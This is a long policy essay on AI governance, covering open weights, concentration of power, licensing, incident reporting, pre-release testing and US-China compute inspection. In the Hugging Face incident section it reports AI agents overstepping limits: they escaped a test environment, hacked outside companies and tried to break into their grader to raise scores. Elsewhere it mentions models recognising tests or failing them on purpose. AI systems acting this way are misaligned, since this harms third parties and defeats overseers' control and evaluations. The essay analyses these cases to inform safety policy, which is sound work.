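Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the United States and China to jointly restrict the most capable open-weight models. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he describes a large cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies cut them off, which would have been impossible if the attackers had been running downloaded copies of open-weight models. But running a downloaded copy also protects honest users, because no company or government can cut them off.

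Open weights may spread power less than open-source software did. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that the benefits of open software "do not cleanly map on to AI". Amodei argues that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. That is partly right, because large models are expensive to run, but a business that can run the same model on several companies' chips has more bargaining power than one that depends on a single developer.

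### Does restricting access make society more fragile?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands can make catastrophes more likely. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises policies they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build AI and bans on open weights. If many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation also reduces the number of outsiders who can do safety research. And if the weights leak or training becomes cheaper, the policy fails after governments have come to rely on it.

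Suppose every hospital uses the same AI model, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw disables it, leaving all the hospitals without AI at once. If the hospitals are instead divided equally among four models, each with the same risk but independent flaws, the average number of hospitals affected stays the same, but the chance that all lose their AI in the same year falls to one in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because developers use similar data and methods and so make similar mistakes.

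Having more models increases the risk of misuse, because a terrorist needs only one that will help. If each model independently has a 10 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one of four will help is 34 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop a terrorist at a later stage, for example by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. Such defences work whichever model the terrorist uses. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly argues that Washington and the industry spend heavily on restricting access to AI models and too little on protecting computer systems.

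This argument is weaker if the danger is an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to contain and that containing one would require central control. They consider that danger less pressing than people using AI for their own ends.

### Access for chosen customers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, opposes restricting advanced AI to the "blessed few". Speaking only for himself in his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he considers several ways AI could turn out badly and points out that preventing one can make another more likely. For instance, tighter control makes misuse harder but could help a small group take power.

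Barak fears, among other things, a government whose AI agents never leak, resign or refuse to go after its political opponents. The executive has adopted AI faster than courts and legislatures have, so they could struggle to restrain it. He therefore wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes how restricted access could become normal. A developer first gives a dangerous model to people who defend computer systems, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone else only when better models exist. The government sees the advantages and starts to turn the practice into a general rule.

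In June 2026, the US government took some steps towards choosing who could use certain AI models. The Commerce Department drew up a list of American organisations that could use Mythos 5. eablair1's *An Americanized Caste System* cites a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the GPT-5.6 preview, although a White House official said the company needed no permission. Kahn reports that the loss of Fable 5 also helped prompt the British government to study what would happen if Britain lost access to American models. These restrictions ended within weeks, too soon to give the chosen customers much of an advantage, but a list that lasted for years could determine which companies survive.

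Some people would restrict the most capable models to national security and AI research because they do not trust the safeguards enough for public release. Barak replies that those are the riskiest uses, and that failures are easier to miss out of public view. The Hugging Face incident, which began in a research environment, supports his argument. He would release strong models widely and monitor their use, so that people planning an attack would fear detection.

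But nobody can monitor a downloaded model, so this plan works only for closed models and gives companies like OpenAI the job of watching their users. Barak tries to limit that power by having AI systems do the monitoring, with strict rules about what they can report and no human access to the data.

### Permission to release

If officials can decide which models to allow, they can reward friends and punish critics. Mallaby complained on 24 June that the government had made Anthropic withdraw a model but had not restricted OpenAI, which also had a powerful hacking model. Two days later OpenAI limited its own release at the government's request, so the difference in treatment was smaller than it first appeared.

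Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes another White House intervention over Mythos. The intervention was not based on a specific law and had no clear threshold. Anthropic could have refused the request, but only by damaging its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

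Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers will grow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wants to stop an ability from spreading has to control more and more people. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold each year. In three years, anyone with $1 million could train one, and a licensing system that began with a few companies would have to cover thousands of businesses and laboratories.

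They suggest three questions to ask about a restriction:

- Does it act on harms that people expect but have not yet seen?
- Does it burden people who are not responsible for the harm?
- Does it bypass the normal process of making law?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the justification should be. The June order against Anthropic does badly on all three questions. The state disclosure laws do better, because they went through legislatures and leave developers free to release their models. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild.

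Governments have sometimes given up powers of this kind. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Mallaby and Transformer instead attribute the disorder of 2026 to Congress's failure to pass a law, which left officials to improvise. Mallaby wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release. They are right that officials have discretion even without a law, but a badly written law could make that discretion permanent.

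In his reply to Sacks, Amodei argues that fair institutions can spread power, and compares courts with mob justice. He says courts protect vulnerable people much better, even if they may seem stuffy and elitist. That is partly because judges apply published law, give reasons and face appeals. A licensing agency would spread power only if it worked under similar constraints. Amodei's proposal would let the government block models only for four kinds of risk, and calls for safeguards against political favouritism.

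### Secrecy

Danger also gives companies a reason to withhold information, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report. The reason may be good, but the public then has to trust the company and a few evaluators about how fast the company's AI is improving.

Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing instructions for an attack would help attackers. Barak thinks AI could make it easier to oversee what is kept secret. Officials could let an AI inspector read far more classified material than they would show any person, because they could erase its memory afterwards. Somebody would still have to choose the inspector's instructions, and Barak wants the democratic process to settle such questions.

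### A race without rules

Amodei answers the charge of concentrating power mainly by arguing that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because better models need more computing power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, opposes restricted access but agrees that building better models is expensive. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and universities that made many of the early breakthroughs can no longer afford to work at the frontier.

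Leaving AI unregulated would preserve competition from open-weight models, but it would not give many more people the chance to build frontier models. Limits on open weights therefore affect the distribution of power more than paperwork does.

A slowdown could help or hurt smaller developers, depending on its terms. Barak worries that a pause would protect the leading companies the way the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that already had the bomb. Amodei says he wants to slow only the very best models, which would help companies that are catching up.

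Suppose one developer is a year behind the leader. If everyone stops training for a year, it will still be a year behind, but if the limit applies only to models stronger than the leader's current best, as in Amodei's version, it can catch up in that time. Amodei's version therefore spreads power, although having more developers at the front can also make a race more dangerous.

### What companies have lobbied for

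OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that the leading companies want strict rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic was ambivalent and objected that the bill's threshold for covering companies was too low. It later supported the milder laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Anthropic could still benefit from those laws. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. For Anthropic, those competitors would mainly be OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, since the laws exempt most start-ups.

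Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three experts discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs". Another said companies were not yet commercially successful enough to care about keeping rivals out, which is no longer true. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

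*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles and found 249 examples of methods that can lead to capture. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest is at stake, both of which are arguments for weaker rules. The count covers only what reporters wrote about, so it doesn't measure how often companies got their way.

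Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. These sources suggest that regulatory capture has more often led to weaker rules than to rules that keep out competitors, though Anthropic may be an exception.

The laws have not visibly changed market shares, but California's had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026, too short a time for a firm conclusion. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, but Kahn attributes this partly to demand for its coding tools. The June order was the government action that most clearly interfered with the market, and it took a product away from Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses of capturing the regulators.

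### Which rules carry the danger

| Rule | Who could gain | Power it gives officials | What would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure above a high revenue threshold | Hardly anyone | Little | Adjusting the threshold as the industry grows |
| Required tests with a published standard | Companies with large testing teams | Moderate | Exemptions for weaker models, deadlines and appeals |
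| Limits on open weights | Developers of closed models | Moderate to large | Covering only models with proven dangerous abilities |
| Access for approved customers | Companies on the list | Large | Public criteria and a short time limit |
| Case-by-case permission to release | Companies in political favour | Very large | A clear law, written reasons and review by a court |

The greatest danger comes from giving officials discretion over who may release or use a model. They can use it without passing a law, and a company that expects to need their approval next year has a reason to keep quiet this year. That discretion may be worth accepting in an emergency, when a model could do grave harm before a court can hear the case, but any emergency order should expire unless officials can justify it in public.

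Disclosure rules that apply only above a high threshold pose little risk of concentrating power. Small companies do not bear the compliance costs, and officials cannot use the rules to favor particular companies. The rules also give journalists, customers and competitors information that the leading companies would otherwise keep private.

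## The case for early safety standards and how to design them

Even a rule that doesn't change the balance of power can fail because it comes at the wrong time or targets the wrong danger. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the timing is difficult. While a technology is new, governments could easily change it, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

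Legislators have already faced both halves of the Collingridge dilemma with AI. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them late, after ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. Open-weight models show the other half, because by the time someone finds a dangerous ability in one, thousands of people may have copies.

### How early rules could have misfired

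Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why he did not want detailed, binding rules in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or do serious harm on its own. But the company did not know what form the dangers would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. Amodei thinks a law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the largest risks.

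His evidence is Anthropic's safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, minor items could take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's policy, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

The 95 percent figure is only an impression, and Anthropic would have had to obey the rules he was arguing against. Still, his argument is a good one against long lists of technical requirements. It is weak against disclosure, which Anthropic supported in the meantime because the reports would show which dangers were real. Collingridge similarly advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover early and correct easily. An early AI law that followed his advice would gather information, let a regulator update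 the technical details and expire unless legislators renewed it.

### Legislating after the first disaster

The alternative is to wait for an accident and then write the law, as Congress did after the drug poisonings of 1937. That works if the technology stays roughly the same while legislators argue. California's first AI safety law took effect almost two years after SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and it mostly requires documents. If AI in general is now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, two years will bring as much progress as four used to, and a law written in response to one model would take effect when models were far more capable.

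Executive agencies can act much faster than legislatures. The Commerce Department took three days to restrict Fable 5, but it had to use export controls, which suited the problem so badly that every customer lost access to the model. A law passed beforehand could have given officials a narrower power and specified when to use it. Without such a law, a small first disaster leads to clumsy rules and some unnecessary harm, and a large enough one may leave no chance to legislate afterward.

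Fast progress can also make rules written in advance outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, could match one that would have needed nine times as much computing when legislators chose that number. Fast progress is therefore a reason to settle procedures and regulatory powers early, but not to fix numerical thresholds in a statute.

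### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

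Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He paused some of OpenAI's training and suggested that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare for what the models can do. In September, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

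Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, as is usual in such tests.

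Sceptics can see all this as ordinary bad security. Companies told models to hack, removed their safeguards and did not check the connection. Anthropic itself once took this view, telling Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later retreated from the letter. If the sceptics are right, developers need to set up their tests properly, and no new law is necessary.

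That explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. A model told it is in a simulation may not realise that it is attacking a real company, but OpenAI's agents left an environment meant to contain them. Amodei worries about what more capable agents would do if they behaved the same way. A sceptic can answer that containment will improve too, and OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training. We can't tell from one incident whether containment or capability will improve faster.

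The incident is better evidence that developers take too few precautions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Joe Benton (2026), who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

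### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its models in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three dangers the assessment covers: models that act against their developer's intentions when the stakes are high, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On the first danger, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch or contain much of the harm a misaligned model attempted.

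In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

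The doubt about methods matters because passing a weak review is little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a review passes every safe model but also 70 percent of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 7 percent. If the review passed only 10 percent of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 1 percent.

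Sceptics can fairly point out that even METR, which exists to look for such dangers, did not find an emergency. But the protection it identified was the model's limited capability, and Anthropic intends each new model to be more capable. Unless alignment and monitoring improve at least as fast, the same review of a later model would find more danger.

Other critics think METR is too gentle. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. An accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. Benton is now moving from Anthropic to METR, which will help METR understand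 Anthropic but will not make it look more independent. A law could stop companies from withdrawing access, but it would be harder to find experts without close social ties to the industry.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Anthropic's search for incidents shows what a reporting duty needs to include. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. In August, while collecting material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

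The public therefore learned of the January incident about eight months after it happened. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The law could fix this cheaply by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and to search them regularly. The fourth case also suggests that outside reviewers help even before they start work, because the company has to organize its records for them.

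The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. California's law counts losing control of a model only if someone is injured or killed, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls. An escape that harms nobody may not qualify. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and others, and regulators usually waive penalties for honest mistakes that people report.

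Disclosure delays almost nothing and gives up almost no lead. But it doesn't stop any developer from going ahead, and companies can still withhold what matters most, as Anthropic did with the evidence behind METR's November estimate. METR had the right to reveal that the company had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, so readers at least know that something important is missing. A law could require companies to give outside reviewers that right.

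### Rules triggered by what a model can do

Some rules take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon unless it has safeguards that block such requests. This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since developers don't have to take a precaution until the danger is near. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 worked roughly this way, and customers waited at most five weeks.

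*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safety measures that would apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. It argues that companies should still thoroughly understand how they train and test their models, and should be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, such as by starting a training run without permission.

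"Significantly" is a hard word to enforce. In a list quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin says that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. People could disagree about whether that is significant automation or just a good assistant. A usable trigger needs a number, a test that produces it, and someone other than the developer to run the test.

Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said its mid-July models had not reached that threshold. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the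 threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. If the mid-July models had already crossed it, the warning came almost four months late.

In the same August report, Anthropic announced changes to two of its thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since the first version of such a threshold is often badly defined. But a company that can change a threshold will be tempted to do so just before reaching it. Changes could require approval from a public regulator, or the old threshold could stay in force for some months after the company announces a new one.

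A developer that adopts stricter triggers than its rivals will lose some of its lead whenever one of its models reaches a trigger. Shared triggers avoid this. They would also have made it harder for Anthropic to argue, as it did in February, that if one company stopped on its own, less careful companies would set the pace of development.

### Tests with the power to block a release

By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies make them badly. He wanted the rules to follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

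Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test any model above a computing threshold in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block the model's release if the risk in any area was unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

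The proposal can be worth the delay even if it removes little of the risk. Suppose advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise prevent nearly every death. By Bostrom's method, a month of testing is justified if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or little more than 1 percent of the original risk. The reduction could be even smaller for a model that saved fewer lives. Testing would hardly change the ranking of American companies, because all of them would take the same tests. A Chinese rival might gain up to a month in public releases, but that gain would not grow with each new model, because American companies could keep training while they waited.

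Aircraft are easier to test than AI models. A wing bends the same way in a laboratory as in flight, but a model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Tests of ability, such as whether a model can design a virus, may be less affected than tests of intentions, although a model could also fail them on purpose. Even in aviation, which has an excellent safety record, the regulator approved the 737 MAX after leaving too much of the safety assessment to the manufacturer.

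Checks before release also come too late for some accidents. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had not been released to anyone. OpenAI now reviews each frontier model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A law could require both reviews, but developers would resist the earlier one more because it would slow their own research. Mowshowitz reports criticism that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws has no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

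The details of a law could also weaken the case for early safety standards. In October Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. He thought it had some good provisions, but it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

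The "four layers of controls and auditing" in the White House accord of September include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but the accord is one page long and voluntary. It mentions possible future laws but gives no details of what they would contain. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

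A country could also make up for the delay from safety tests by approving drugs faster. Amodei worries that agencies designed for slower progress will hold up the medicines AI helps to discover. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trial patients. Cutting a year from the regulatory process would save patients much more time than cancelling a month of tests on the model that helped to find the drug.

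### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies signed it on the first day. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

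The AI workers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The request is modest enough that people who disagree about whether to slow down now can support it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, supported it and also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in a statement on 4 August (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

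Inspection methods take years to design and test, so developing them early makes sense even for someone who expects never to use them. A government that begins only after an accident will have to trust its rivals' promises or do without an agreement.

### Checking a slowdown

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips.

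Inspectors could catch such a run without watching every chip. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether the records explained the copies on a random sample of chips. If a developer hid the year-long run among 100,000 declared chips, about 8 percent of them would be involved. A sample of 50 would include at least one of these with a probability of

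1 − 0.92⁵⁰,

or about 98 percent.

This does not help with chips that nobody has declared, so an agreement would also need a way to track chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of suppliers makes that possible, but smuggling makes it harder, and any agreement with China would have to cover the chips Chinese developers rent abroad. Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared site, but they give only a rough idea of its computing power and cannot show whether its computers are training a model or running one for customers.

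Research is much harder to inspect than training. Automated development could make models more capable through thousands of small experiments, each using far less computing power than a limit would allow. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power goes to research, how much of the work AI does, and how quickly the models are improving. METR has started to measure some of this at Anthropic, with access the company granted voluntarily. It is hard to imagine China or the United States giving the other's inspectors as much access. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but those supervisors work for the government of the country they are in.

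Other signs of cheating include unexplained electricity use, employees who speak out, and a public model that is suddenly much better than its developer's declared computing power could explain. Any of these could have an innocent cause, but together they might be good enough, because an agreement does not require perfect inspection. Judging by the earlier model of two mistrustful firms, how soon each side learns of the other's cheating usually matters most. If the United States stopped completely while China secretly continued at full speed, an American lead of three months would last about three months. Inspections that exposed the cheating within that time would let American companies resume while they were still ahead.

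### Talks between the United States and China

Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September 2026, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps and the encouragement of further cooperation. By early December the two governments had not agreed on any limit on AI development.

A hotline can still prevent a serious mistake. If AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and hacked a power company in the other, officials there might think they were under attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But a hotline only helps if the officials using it know what happened. Under the American laws, companies report serious incidents to the states, so the federal government might learn of an escape after the Chinese government did.

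Amodei wants cooperation with China while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. The controls make a deal more attractive to Americans because they protect the American lead if the deal fails. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown with the controls in place was meant to keep China in second place. They could more easily accept an agreement that limited only models beyond the current best, because China could still catch up, but Americans would like that agreement less for the same reason.

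### Evasion, military exemptions and pauses that never end

Treaties work much better when they limit things that inspectors can count. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale with a secret programme that produced the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but the ideas that make AI training cheaper are easier to hide than germs.

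Armies would probably demand an exemption, and governments might refuse to sign without one. Even a small exemption could defeat the purpose, since a site with 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. One compromise would let inspectors count the chips entering a military site and measure its electricity use without seeing the work inside. Each side would then know the most computation the other could be running there, but not what it was for.

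Some critics fear that a pause on AI would never end, and they could point to the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982 and promised to reconsider it by 1990, but ending it takes a three-quarters majority, and it is still in force. Japan also evaded the ban by continuing to hunt under an exemption for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, but Japan started a new one there the next year. Many people are glad that the ban has lasted, since it probably saved several species. But if opponents of an AI pause could not find enough votes to end it, patients could wait longer for new treatments.

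The voting rule therefore matters as much as the review date. A pause that expires unless most members vote to renew it will probably end too early if there is a real danger, and one that continues until most members vote to end it will probably last too long. A speed limit is less prone to either mistake because governments can loosen it gradually as they learn more. Amodei, who considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, takes this approach. His outline for a law in November combined risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

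### Comparing the designs

| Design | Benefits delayed | Lead given up | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Hardly any | Hardly any | A little directly; more if others act on the reports |
| Safeguards triggered by ability | None until a model reaches the trigger, then weeks or months | Some if only one company has the trigger | Depends on who measures and who can change the trigger |
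| Required tests with power to block | Weeks for a model that passes, longer for one that fails | Little among companies under the same law; perhaps weeks to a foreign rival | Substantial for dangers that tests detect; little inside the company |
| Coordinated slowdown | Months or years | Little if everyone complies, a lot if cheating goes unnoticed | Potentially the most, if researchers use the time well |

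Reports and outside evaluators are less demanding than the other designs and make those easier to run. Nobody can set a sensible trigger without knowing what current models do, or write a good test without a record of past failures. Inspectors who have never worked inside an American company are unlikely to do well in a Chinese one. A government that is unsure about a slowdown therefore has a good reason to begin with reports and outside evaluators. But it should not spend ten years on this stage if METR is right that the main protection in 2026 was the models' limited ability.

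The new US Congress could decide how far federal AI regulation goes. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda. Strong legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump calls the danger a hoax. He might sign a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state ones, which would leave the country with less protection than it has now.

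Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, and WilmerHale expects it to do both. Committees could demand the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report and the internal warnings OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored. They could review this material in private, to keep it from competitors, and then decide whether the voluntary accord is enough.
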